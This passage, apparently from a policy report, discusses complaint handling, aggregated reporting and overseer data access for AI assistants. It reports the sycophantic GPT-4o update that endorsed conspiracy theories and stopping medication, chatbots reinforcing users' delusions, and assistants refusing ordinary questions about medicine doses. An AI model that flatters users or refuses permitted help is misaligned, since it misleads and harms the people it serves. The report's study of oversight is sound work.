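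Ombudspersons report similar pressure. The Office of the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026) describes a growing number of complaints in New Zealand that appear to be AI-generated, though it gives no count. Some take investigators a long time because they lack focus or include irrelevant and inaccurate details. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) reports that complaints to The Property Ombudsman in Britain rose by more than 50% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. It cites housing reform and greater awareness of consumers' rights as causes alongside AI. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has asked people to keep their submissions short (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*).

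The broadest evidence comes from *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), which collects 84 surges in demand for public services that officials or other credible sources attributed to AI. Requests became more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. The paper does not claim that AI caused the surges, some of which began before ChatGPT's release. A few cases involved organized attacks, but most involved ordinary people acting in good faith. Some of these people probably already had sound complaints but had found the paperwork too difficult, so an office that treated every AI-written complaint as spam would shut out people the technology had helped.

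### Five thousand complaints a week

An office for AI assistants would attract complainants who have a complaint-writing tool open in front of them. Its caseload is hard to predict, but even a tiny complaint rate produces large numbers. If one conversation in a million led to a complaint, ChatGPT's billion users alone would produce these totals, depending on how often they use it:

| Assumed conversations per user per week | Complaints per week | Complaints per year |
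|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 52,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 260,000 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 1,040,000 |

At five conversations per user, the office would receive about eleven times as many complaints a year as Appeals Centre Europe, but only 4% as many as the CFPB. The CFPB can handle that volume because it leaves most of the work to the companies. In 2025 it sent 90% of complaints to them, nearly always within a day, and they closed just over half of those with only an explanation. An ombudsperson has to investigate complaints, so if each case took five hours, 5,000 complaints a week would require more than 700 full-time caseworkers. The assumed rate of one complaint per million conversations may also be too low, particularly if assistants start offering to file complaints themselves.

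Requiring people to complain to the developer first would greatly reduce the number of cases an ombudsperson's office has to handle. Social media platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users in the EU contested through the platforms' own systems, according to *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026). Without those systems, dispute bodies would face far more cases. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau now similarly tells people to dispute credit report errors with the credit agency before they complain to the bureau.

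Charging complainants would reduce the number of complaints faster, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that fees and similar obstacles particularly deter poorer and less digitally skilled people. Limiting how many complaints one person may file doesn't make each complaint shorter. A short form with a word limit and a place to attach the signed conversation would keep complaints short without charging anyone, and would collect the evidence investigators need.

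The office would then need to triage complaints by urgency and type before investigating them. Staff should see a complaint about advice on suicide or a dangerous dose the same day, while software could redirect billing questions. About half of the disputes sent to Appeals Centre Europe were ineligible. If the same share were ineligible here, about 2,500 complaints a week would remain.

Investigators could take a random sample of 200 of the 2,500 eligible complaints, which would occupy about 29 full-time caseworkers at five hours per complaint. The sample would show what share of the eligible complaints were justified, to within about seven percentage points. But if 25 of the 2,500 concerned the same serious fault, the sample would still have roughly a 12% chance of including none of them. Sampling also leaves more than nine in ten complainants without an investigation of their own. They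 should at least receive the findings from similar cases and be able to request a full investigation if their own case differs.

Group complaints suit AI assistants better than most other products, because users share the same model. If 300 carers complained about refusals to discuss doses, the office could run one set of tests, issue one finding for all of them, and have less reason to suspect that a single refusal was a fluke. Dai and colleagues would go further and look for such patterns across all reports about a system. A patients' organization could bring the case for people who lack the time or confidence to complain. The Berkeley paper similarly calls for letting civil society groups represent consumers.

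Appeals Centre Europe's experience suggests that such groups can bring strong cases. It overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the disputes it reviewed from digiQ, a Slovak group whose disputes were mostly about hate speech in Slovak. The rate was 70% for all the disputes it reviewed over hate speech that platforms had left up. But well-organized groups could fill most of an office's time with their own concerns. The office could guard against this by reserving part of its investigators' time for randomly selected complaints from individuals.

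## From individual complaints to changed rules

An ombudsperson who finds that an assistant wrongly refused a carer's question has settled one case. Before changing a rule, the developer also needs to know how many other people had the same problem, who they were, and whether the rule caused it. Closed complaints may not contain this information, because caseworkers record what they need to resolve each case.

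### Many reports about one system

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting to address these questions. An administrator combines people's reports about one AI system over time to work out how it behaves, and acts when the combined reports meet a stated condition. In their speculative example, ChatGPT users send in a transcript with a note, and OpenAI restores the previous version if the reports show that the newest model flatters people dangerously. They know of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

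Fixing the condition in advance makes it harder for an administrator to decide afterwards that the evidence falls short. The mechanism can also accept reports from people who don't use the system. For example, a woman could report that a chatbot has been telling her husband for two weeks that he is a "chosen one", which he is unlikely to report himself.

The choice of administrator affects what the reports can achieve:

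| Administrator | Advantages | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT | Knows when the model changed and can correct it | Can ignore the findings or keep them secret |
| Deployer, such as a hospital that uses an AI program to write up appointments | Can change how its staff use the system and press the developer for a fix | Sees only its own setting and cannot retrain the model |
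| Outsider, such as a public agency or nonprofit | Can publish findings, campaign or go to court | Knows little beyond the reports and may run out of money |

UberCheats illustrates the last weakness. Outsiders built this browser extension to check Uber's payments to its couriers, and it no longer exists. A public agency with steady funding and a right to the developer's usage figures would be in a stronger position than any of the three usually is.

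Existing collections of AI failures serve other purposes. Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, mostly gather news events involving any kind of AI system. One entry describes police in New Orleans using facial recognition software despite a ban. Such entries show what kinds of harm occur, but counting them doesn't reveal how often a particular assistant fails. Flaw disclosure programs let outsiders report a fault to people who can fix it, sometimes for a reward, and staff usually handle each report separately. If 300 people report the same fault, staff treat one report as useful and the other 299 as duplicates, whereas aggregated reporting uses the duplicates as evidence that the fault is widespread.

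### Vaccine reports and bank complaints

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) is the closest precedent. Patients may report a health problem after vaccination, and manufacturers and health workers must report certain ones. One report proves little, since people fall ill after vaccination for many reasons. Officials therefore look for problems that are reported unusually often after a particular vaccine, then investigate and warn the public if necessary.

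The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, forwards complaints to companies for an individual reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from insights in its complaint database, although academics have found troubling trends there. The database may have more influence than this suggests, because the bureau has long said that complaints help it decide which companies to examine. Still, forwarding a complaint gets one customer an answer but doesn't require anyone to look for others with the same problem. An office for AI assistants would have to both get individuals an answer and look for problems that many people share.

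*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly reports can reveal a pattern. COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, among young men. The researchers went through the VAERS reports of myocarditis in the order they arrived and compared 29 groups defined by age and sex. They flagged a group once its share of the reports clearly exceeded a chosen multiple (2, 2.5 or 3) of its share of vaccinated people. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports. An office using the test would have flagged this group between late February and late April 2021.

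Someone who checks after every report will eventually find a surprising result by chance, so the researchers used sequential tests, which require stronger evidence to allow for the repeated checks. They limited the chance of ever wrongly flagging a group to about 10%, however many reports arrived. The researchers already knew to look at myocarditis because doctors had published case studies of it, but an office that monitors an assistant will often not know in advance which problem to count.

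### Sixty reports out of a thousand

The harder problem is that some people are more likely to report than others. Suppose an agency has collected 1,000 reports of unusable answers from an assistant. Speakers of one language make up 2% of users but filed 60 of the reports. If every group had problems equally often and was equally likely to report them, this group would file about 20, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Sixty is nine standard deviations above that, far too many to be due to chance.

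However, a community newspaper may have told its readers about the reporting form. If the group makes up 2% of users but reports problems at twice the rate of other users, its expected share of reports is 4/(4 + 98), or 3.9%. At three times the rate, its expected share is 6/(6 + 98), or 5.8%.

| Group's reporting rate, compared with other users | Reports expected if problems are equally common | Standard deviation | How far 60 is above the expected number |
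|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 | 4.4 | 9.1 standard deviations |
| Twice as high | 39 | 6.1 | 3.4 standard deviations |
| Three times as high | 58 | 7.4 | 0.3 standard deviations |

The excess is still clear if the group reports twice as often, but it disappears if the group reports three times as often. The agency cannot determine from the reports alone which row applies.

Dai and colleagues express this as a general lower limit on the group's risk. Let β be the group's share of reports divided by its share of users, which is 6%/2% = 3 here. Let *b* be the largest plausible value for the group's number of reports per actual problem, divided by the average for all users. The group's true risk is then at least β/*b* times the average. If *b* is 2, the group has problems at least 1.5 times as often as the average user, but if *b* is 3, the lower limit is 1 and the agency has no evidence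 of a difference.

Unequal reporting can also hide a problem. If the form exists only in English, speakers of the other language might report problems at a third of the usual rate. If they also had problems three times as often as everyone else, they would file about 20 of the 1,000 reports, which is what the agency would expect if nothing were wrong.

A simulation with real mortgage data tested whether reports from refused applicants could identify groups whose financially healthy members were refused loans unusually often. In one version, the reports were misleading because applicants in poor financial health were the most likely to report. At one setting, the fastest test raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had a true risk only 5% above average. A more cautious test needed 1,688 reports and flagged groups whose risk was 71% above average. An agency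 that reacts to the first alarm may therefore spend its effort on the wrong groups.

In the language example, the agency can check the alarm without knowing the reporting rates. It can give the assistant the same requests in both languages and compare the answers, or ask a random sample of users from each group whether they had the problem. The 60 reports justify these checks, but they are poor evidence on their own for rewriting a rule.

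### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Public complaints have already changed a model's behavior, though without any formal system for reporting problems. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Users posted examples in which it supported conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication.

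According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its brief first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It also said that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users, and that it was exploring ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into the defaults. The programmer Simon Willison called this post relatively thin, but he welcomed the company's longer account of May 2 and compared it to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

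The longer account traces the failure through training and testing. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including new ways to use memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score the model is trained to raise. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

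OpenAI's tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to choose between the good results and the testers' unease. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The ratings were also aggregated public feedback, collected on an enormous scale, and they probably made the problem worse. A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer at the time, and people often like flattery. By contrast, a user who reports that the assistant praised a plan to stop taking medication explains what happened and why it matters. An oversight body should therefore be wary of a developer that offers satisfaction scores as proof that the public approves of its rules.

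The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI changed its process rather than its rules. It added sycophancy tests, planned optional early testing by users in some cases, and promised to treat behavior and personality problems as reasons to block a release and to announce even subtle updates. These changes were substantial, but OpenAI chose them itself, and no outside body was responsible for checking whether it kept to them.

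### Complaints that did not spread

Complaints about sycophancy were well suited to social media because the problem affected nearly everyone and a screenshot of ChatGPT praising an absurd idea was both funny and alarming. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter (now X) roughly aggregated these complaints, showing OpenAI that many people had the same problem and considered it serious.

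At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT appeared to have reinforced "spiritual delusions". Many of these crises had begun weeks before the April update, so the update could not fully explain them and reversing it could not fully resolve them. They developed over conversations too long to show in a screenshot, and each account seemed to concern only one family. National magazines and newspapers covered them, but OpenAI did not respond as decisively as it had with the rollback, which may be largely because the problem was harder to fix. It updated GPT-5 Instant for people in distress in October 2025, about five months after the first press report that the researchers found.

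Reddit posts contained an earlier warning, but nobody was counting them. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, from December 2022 to November 2025. The researchers used software to group the posts into 128 recurring themes and a language model to label which posts belonged to each. They dropped themes that were too generic, too rare or off-topic, then tested whether the trend in each remaining theme changed when OpenAI released a major model or feature.

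Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both trends turned upward when OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Only 364 posts belonged to both groups, out of 2,253 on therapy and 2,926 on companionship. The timing suggests that GPT-4o caused the increases but does not prove it, because OpenAI introduced other features that spring and summer, including memory and a more natural voice mode.

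The researchers also built a monitoring method that uses only the posts available at each date. It could have raised an alert about therapy on October 29, 2024, six months before the sycophantic update. The alert's usefulness is less certain. Versions that relied on the themes found in early 2023 never raised one, and the researchers chose to track therapy after they knew it had become important. The test also looked for growth of more than 5%, which doesn't measure harm. About a fifth of the posts about therapy but not companionship were personal stories of ChatGPT's positive impact. The alert would have given an overseer grounds to ask OpenAI for its own figures and to study long emotional conversations, but not to demand a ban on them.

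OpenAI was partly aware of the risk. In August 2024, three months after releasing GPT-4o, it published a document about the model that discussed users' emotional reliance on it. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been tracking the issue closely for about a year, but outsiders could not see what that tracking showed. A later OpenAI paper reported that only 1.9% of messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. In the week after GPT-5's release, however, at least 406 of the forum's 1,332 complaint posts about it (30.5%) involved emotional use. These percentages measure different things, messages and complaints, but together they suggest that a rare use can matter a great deal to the people concerned.

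Reddit's users tend to be younger and more educated than ChatGPT's, and more of them are white men. But a few enthusiasts did not dominate the forum, since around half of each day's posts came from people posting there for the first time.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The complaints about GPT-5 came largely from people who wanted GPT-4o back. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users without a transition period. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying users.

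In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from that week. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described work that depended on it. Lai found that the loss of choice helped turn private grievances into a protest about users' rights. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people often write such posts to make an impression on an audience.

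In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the campaign until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten each. Wu used a language model to classify the posts. Among the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count toward two reasons.

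Posting peaked in February 2026, when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT and this time did not reverse its decision. OpenAI (2026) gave two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share was low partly because most people could no longer choose the model, and it could still represent many people. As a rough guide, 0.1% of 500 million users is half a million, about 80 times the number of accounts in Wu's collection.

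OpenAI says the earlier complaints, from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" (two of its paid plans), directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have warmer personalities and settings for tone. The campaign therefore led to changes in later models, although it failed to save GPT-4o. People without a paid plan had less leverage. So did people GPT-4o had harmed, because someone whose brother had become delusional while talking to it was unlikely to join a campaign to keep it.

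Some users built their own imitations of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, 2026). The campaign was still going in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (*下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026), and one supporter proposed that OpenAI release the retired model's parameters so that others could run it. Similar complaints followed in November 2026, when OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, another popular model (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026).

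A standing body could have considered the campaign's demands separately. Whether an assistant should be as warm as GPT-4o is a difficult question, because the warmth that comforted some users may have deepened other people's dependence. It is much easier to decide whether people deserve notice before a model is retired. A rule requiring, for example, three months' notice and a way to move one's conversations elsewhere would have met a reasonable demand without keeping any particular model available. Three retirements that upset users have provided enough experience to write such a rule.

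### Other routes from a case to a rule

Many ombudspersons, including the European Ombudsman, who oversees the EU's institutions, can open an investigation on their own initiative, without waiting for the number of reports to reach a threshold. An AI ombudsperson could have used this power in late 2024 to ask how people were using ChatGPT for emotional support, before anyone had filed a complaint. The power is particularly useful for harms that victims don't recognize, since someone persuaded of a delusion by a chatbot has no reason to complain. The ombudsperson needs some freedom to choose what to investigate, but should publish the reasons for each choice, to reduce the risk of simply investigating whatever is in the news.

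Another route is Britain's "super-complaint", which government-designated consumer groups, such as Which? and Citizens Advice, can submit about a market they believe significantly harms consumers. The regulator must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. Citizens Advice used this procedure in 2005 against payment protection insurance, which lenders were selling with loans, often to people who could never have made a claim. After a long market investigation and a legal challenge, a ban on selling the insurance together with a loan took effect in 2012.

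The deadline brought a prompt answer, but the new rule took more than six years. An AI version could keep the deadline and apply it to the developer. If a designated patients' group showed that an assistant often refused to discuss ordinary doses, the developer would have 90 days to change the rule, correct the model or explain its refusal. The government should not have full control over which groups are designated, though, because it could choose only those that share its views.

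Precedents change rules even more slowly, but they accumulate. If an ombudsperson publishes decisions with reasons, other complainants can cite them, and the developer can settle similar cases without a new investigation. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service publishes its final decisions, and British financial firms are expected to learn from the relevant ones, look for the root causes of complaints, and consider customers who had the same problem but never complained.

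With AI models, some parts of a precedent last longer than others. A finding that the assistant refused the carer's question in 46 of 200 tests applies to one model and may be out of date within months. But an interpretation of the specification, such as the ruling that a question about a parent's safe dose counts as general medical information, holds until someone changes the text. If an ombudsperson keeps having to explain the same sentence of the specification, the developer should probably rewrite that sentence.

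### From a confirmed pattern to new wording

In the invented example about language, suppose the agency removes duplicates, tests the same requests in both languages, and confirms that the assistant gives this group more unusable answers. Staff then read the 60 reports and find that most come from immigrants who asked for letters to landlords, schools or tax offices. The assistant wrote the letters in the users' own language, which the recipients could not read.

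Next the agency has to find the cause. It could be a fault in the model, a deployer's system prompt or a feature of the app, and none of these would call for a new rule. In this case the assistant is following a default in the specification:

> The assistant answers in the language of the user's message.

The agency sends the developer its test results with a few reports, after removing personal details, and asks for a change. The developer drafts one:

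> The assistant answers in the language of the user's message. If the user asks for a text that someone else will read, the assistant writes it in a language the recipient is likely to understand and adds a translation for the user.

Before adopting the draft, the developer tries it on other groups. For example, a user in Montreal who writes in English to an English-speaking friend should not receive a letter in French. The draft then goes through public review, and the developer changes the model and tests it. The developer should also tell the people who reported the problem what it did, because they are best placed to notice if the change fails and may not report again if they never hear back. The agency keeps counting complaints, with a date set for deciding whether the problem has gone away.

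A confirmed pattern does not always justify a new rule. In April 2025 the existing rule was sound but the model broke it, so OpenAI needed better tests. Complainants may also be right that something changed but wrong about what it was. Supporters of GPT-4o called its successors cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT models, concluded that the difference was not in empathy. A rule requiring more empathy might have made the model more flattering without giving those users what they missed.

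Complaints also come mostly from one side. Someone whom an assistant refuses to help with a poison can report the refusal, while the person it protected never learns of it. A rule may therefore be good even if it draws ten thousand complaints. Conversely, a few shocking reports can lead a developer to forbid a whole subject, and thousands of people then lose useful answers without complaining. Before the agency asks for a change, it should use tests and random samples of users to estimate how many people the present rule helps.

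Sometimes the facts are clear but people still disagree, for example about how affectionate an assistant should be. Counting reports cannot settle such questions, so the agency would do better to refer them to a citizen panel. If the developer keeps a rule despite a confirmed pattern, it should publish the figures, its reasons, and the evidence that would make it reconsider.

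## The information overseers need

In the example about letters, the agency had to find out whether the bad answers came from the model, a deployer's system prompt or a feature of the app. User reports could not show which, because only the developer and its business customers hold the relevant records. In *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, called a related problem the "use case information gap". Many companies let outsiders test their products for harmful uses but told them nothing about how people used those products. Companies have since published more, but mostly records they chose themselves.

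### Seven kinds of record

To judge a behavior policy, an overseeing body needs at least the following records. The last column describes OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026.

| Record | Question it answers | Who holds it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every version of the text, with reasons | What changed, and why? | Developer | Mostly. OpenAI posts versions of its Model Spec and Anthropic posts its current constitution, but they explain only some changes. |
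| Unpublished guidelines | What does training reward beyond the published text? | Developer | Only examples |
| System prompts | What instructions came before the conversation? | Developer for its own app, deployers for theirs | Anthropic publishes the one for Claude.ai. Other deployers may keep theirs secret. |
| Dates of model changes | Which version gave this answer? | Developer | Largely, though unintended changes may appear late or never |
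| Internal test results | What did the developer know before release? | Developer and any outside testers | Selected results |
| Complaint data | What do people report going wrong? | Developer and deployers | No regular figures |
| Samples of real use | How does the model behave with real people? | Developer and deployers | Summaries only |

Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, the most useful records for overseers would have been those describing the expert testers' doubts and the change to the reward signal. Outsiders learned about both only after the update had failed.

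Outsiders can track published texts without the companies' help. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* follows policies at 59 AI platforms and keeps old versions, so a company cannot quietly replace a public page. But outside archives cannot include guidelines that a company never posted.

Overseers need system prompts because a transcript can be misleading without one. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined conversations donated by users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. The transcripts did not include the settings chosen by users or the platforms, so if a Character.AI persona encouraged a user's dependence, the researchers could not tell whether the platform or the persona's creator had caused it.

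An overseer also needs to know whom to ask for these prompts. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) observed that governments and the public knew little about how different sectors were deploying AI. A list of a developer's large business customers would therefore be a useful eighth record, even if the developer shared it only in confidence.

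### An algorithm register in a Dutch city

Some governments already publish records of this kind about their own software. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch city's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms the city uses. They focused on the entry for Avola, a program that applies welfare law to applicants' data to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. The participants were four city employees, two people from civil society groups and two from the municipal ombudsman's office.

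The city had assessed the program's effects on privacy and on fundamental rights, but the register listed only "yes" for each assessment. The ombudsman and civil society staff found this insufficient because it did not show who had done the assessments or what the results were. Civil society staff also could not tell when the assessments took place, or whether they still applied to the version of Avola in use.

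The city then let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. They found no evidence of violations, but the answer to a question about error rates was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The document mentioned legal tests before deployment without describing them. An ombudsperson who obtained this file would still have struggled to help someone who thought they had wrongly lost their benefits because of the program. Overseers therefore need the power to make an organization take new measurements, as well as the right to see what it has already written down.

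One member of the ombudsman's staff thought the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power" and cared more about how a citizen was affected than how the system worked. An ombudsperson for AI assistants might also learn more from one conversation and its system prompt than from a long technical file. The study is small and covers one program, but Rotterdam's Court of Auditors had also criticized that city's register because it was unclear whom it was meant to inform. A developer that announces it has tested a model for political bias, without giving the questions, the scores and the model version, similarly gives readers little useful information.

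### Four grades of access

Overseers need different levels of access. They can read public documents or, under a duty of secrecy, confidential files. They can submit supervised queries, which the developer's system answers with totals, without revealing individual records. The deepest access is inspection at the developer's premises, where they work with the original records.

Suppose complaints suggest that an assistant has started refusing ordinary questions about medicine doses. Access could work as follows:

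| Grade | Citizen panel | Ombudsperson | Expert auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Reads the rule and the developer's reasons for it | Uses the rule as the standard for judging a complaint | Uses them to decide what to look for |
| Confidential files | Receives a summary from the ombudsperson or auditor | Reads the complainant's conversation, the system prompt and any medical guideline | Reads all versions, test results and staff discussions of the change |
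| Supervised queries | Commissions a few and sees the totals | Checks how many other people had the problem | Writes the queries and compares periods before and after the change |
| Inspection on site | Relies on the auditor | Visits if the company's records contradict the complainant's | Traces the company's figures back to the original logs |

A panel of 100 people would find it hard to keep a secret, and could not easily defend a recommendation based on evidence nobody else may see. Its members can decide whether a rule is fair without seeing the logs, but they need someone they trust to have seen them. A panel should therefore be able to choose its own auditor and send that person back to the logs with further questions.

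### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

Anthropic tried supervised queries in a pilot that it reported in August 2026. It believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. The participants were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

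Each team wrote a fixed set of questions, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point. Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio, used Claude to answer them for every conversation in the team's own sample of about 250,000 from April and May 2026. The universities' samples came from Claude.ai, and METR's came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic Insights then counted the multiple-choice answers, grouped similar open-ended answers into clusters, and used Claude to describe each cluster. It dropped clusters with too few conversations or accounts. The researchers received the descriptions and totals but never saw the conversations.

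The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. The Stanford team tested each of its questions on ten conversations (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*). The model's answers initially matched the researchers' 56% of the time, and the team reworded the questions until the answers matched every time. Ten conversations are too few to be reassuring, because a question that the model gets wrong 26% of the time would still pass a test on ten new conversations about once in 20 attempts. Anthropic also found that some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude conversations, because people use Claude differently from the chatbot in WildChat.

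The Stanford team found that the user led the work in 72% of conversations, and that about half contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding. Among conversations with a task to assess, 56% involved consequential or high-stakes work, which affects other people or is hard to undo. Anthropic's summary describes this as "over half of Claude conversations". But 34% of conversations contained no actionable task, so the share of all conversations was about 37%. Outsiders can catch such a slip because the Stanford paper is public and Anthropic released the totals each team received.

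Oxford and METR had only early results in August. Oxford found that people tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed, and to be more positive when it was warm. METR's analysis suggested that newer models save programmers more time. None of the three studies tested whether Claude was following its constitution, though researchers could use the same method to count how often it volunteers a political opinion.

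The agreements limited Anthropic's review to four matters: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The teams could publish findings that embarrassed the company. However, Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted and paid for the analysis, and its own Societal Impacts team made the final decision on what to share. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company redacted or removed clusters covering between 3.0% and 4.3% of conversations in each study because they described how users had evaded its safeguards, and it gave the researchers brief reasons. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made them misleading. These are fairly generous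 terms for researchers, but a critical overseer would want an outside referee for disputes, since "accuracy" and "confidential information" can be interpreted broadly.

Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more, to try to identify users from the material it planned to publish. They identified nobody, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to require more users per cluster. The audit is good evidence that publishing these totals was safe, but Anthropic did not ask the specialists to check whether the totals gave a complete picture of how people use Claude.

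### What the totals can hide

The pilot left out everyone who uses Claude through a Team or Enterprise account or through the programming interface. If a pharmacy chain had instructed Claude to refuse questions about doses in its app, the sample would not have included those refusals. It would also have missed conversations from a business that had switched off balanced answers on politics. Other research shows that companies can study business use without reading the chats. For *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), researchers analyzed conversations with Microsoft's M365 Copilot in an "eyes-off" environment that released only anonymized totals. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) used de-identified data from ChatGPT Enterprise. Contracts with customers are more likely than technical limits to keep business use out of studies like the pilot.

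A company that chooses the dates can also miss a problem, deliberately or not. Stanford's sample covered April 25 to May 9, and a period that short could easily miss a temporary fault such as OpenAI's accidental change to GPT-5.2 Thinking. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its dates to hide anything, and METR's dates usefully included the days before and after a model release. An overseer should be able to ask for a before-and-after comparison following any change.

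Rare behavior can go unreported even when the sample is fair. If the tool drops every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations, a behavior has to occur in at least one in 5,000 conversations to get its own cluster in a sample of 250,000. On a service with 100 million conversations a week, something slightly rarer could happen nearly 20,000 times a week without appearing separately in the results. The tool also examines each conversation by itself, and the pilot did not follow users over time, so it would have been poorly suited to finding delusions that grew over weeks of talking to a chatbot.

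The results can also exaggerate problems. Anthropic warns that a cluster of ordinary agreement may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy", and that asking for a fault in every conversation will produce one. It strongly advises against using the clusters to measure how common a harm is. Its published accuracy figures cover only the topics of conversations, not judgments about the model's behavior, which matter most to overseers. Critics who ignore these warnings could overstate a finding, though a company could also cite the warnings to dismiss a sound one.

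On-site inspection could resolve much of this. The developer would report how many conversations each product had each day, and the overseer would pick the dates and products and draw a random sample. A tool would label the conversations by choosing from fixed answers to questions about behavior, including "nothing notable". To check the tool's work, an auditor would read a small random sample with names removed. If the tool had labeled all 300 conversations in that sample correctly, the auditor could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 1%.

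### Conversations collected without the companies

Public transcripts offer a partial check on company figures. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, an independent project led by Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, a recent PhD graduate of MIT. The project combined seven existing collections, gathered with users' consent, that contain 24,521 conversations from 2023 to 2025 between about 5,000 people and 52 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The team labeled the conversations for 145 features, such as topic and sensitive content, and released the labels without republishing the chats.

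A company's choice of sample can leave out conversations that overseers need to see. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) reports that when the team applied Anthropic's method for selecting work-related conversations to its own collection, 48% of the conversations were excluded. Of the excluded conversations, 27.5% contained harassment or hate and 16.7% contained sexual content, compared with 5.66% and 2.4% in Anthropic's analysis. Anthropic designed the method for research on the economy and had no duty to study relationships or abuse. But someone who relied on that research to judge Claude's behavior would miss many of the conversations where Claude's rules matter most.

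The Observatory's own sample has different gaps. People may not donate their most embarrassing conversations, and the seven collections used different recruitment methods. The sample also averages only about 470 conversations per model, too few to show whether a revised rule had an effect. According to *sharetrawl* (2026), another public collection, such datasets also lag current use by 6 to 12 months and often leave out harmful answers. Dai sees fundamental challenges in reconstructing a company's data from the outside and is cautiously optimistic about Anthropic's program.

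Researchers can collect much larger samples if enough people agree to take part. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyzed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a year of chats shared by 73,852 people in the United States. Although these people also chose to join and all live in one country, researchers could compare figures from a panel like this with OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers only accounts that individuals manage. A large difference would give an overseer a reason to ask for the underlying records.

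### What the law lets overseers demand

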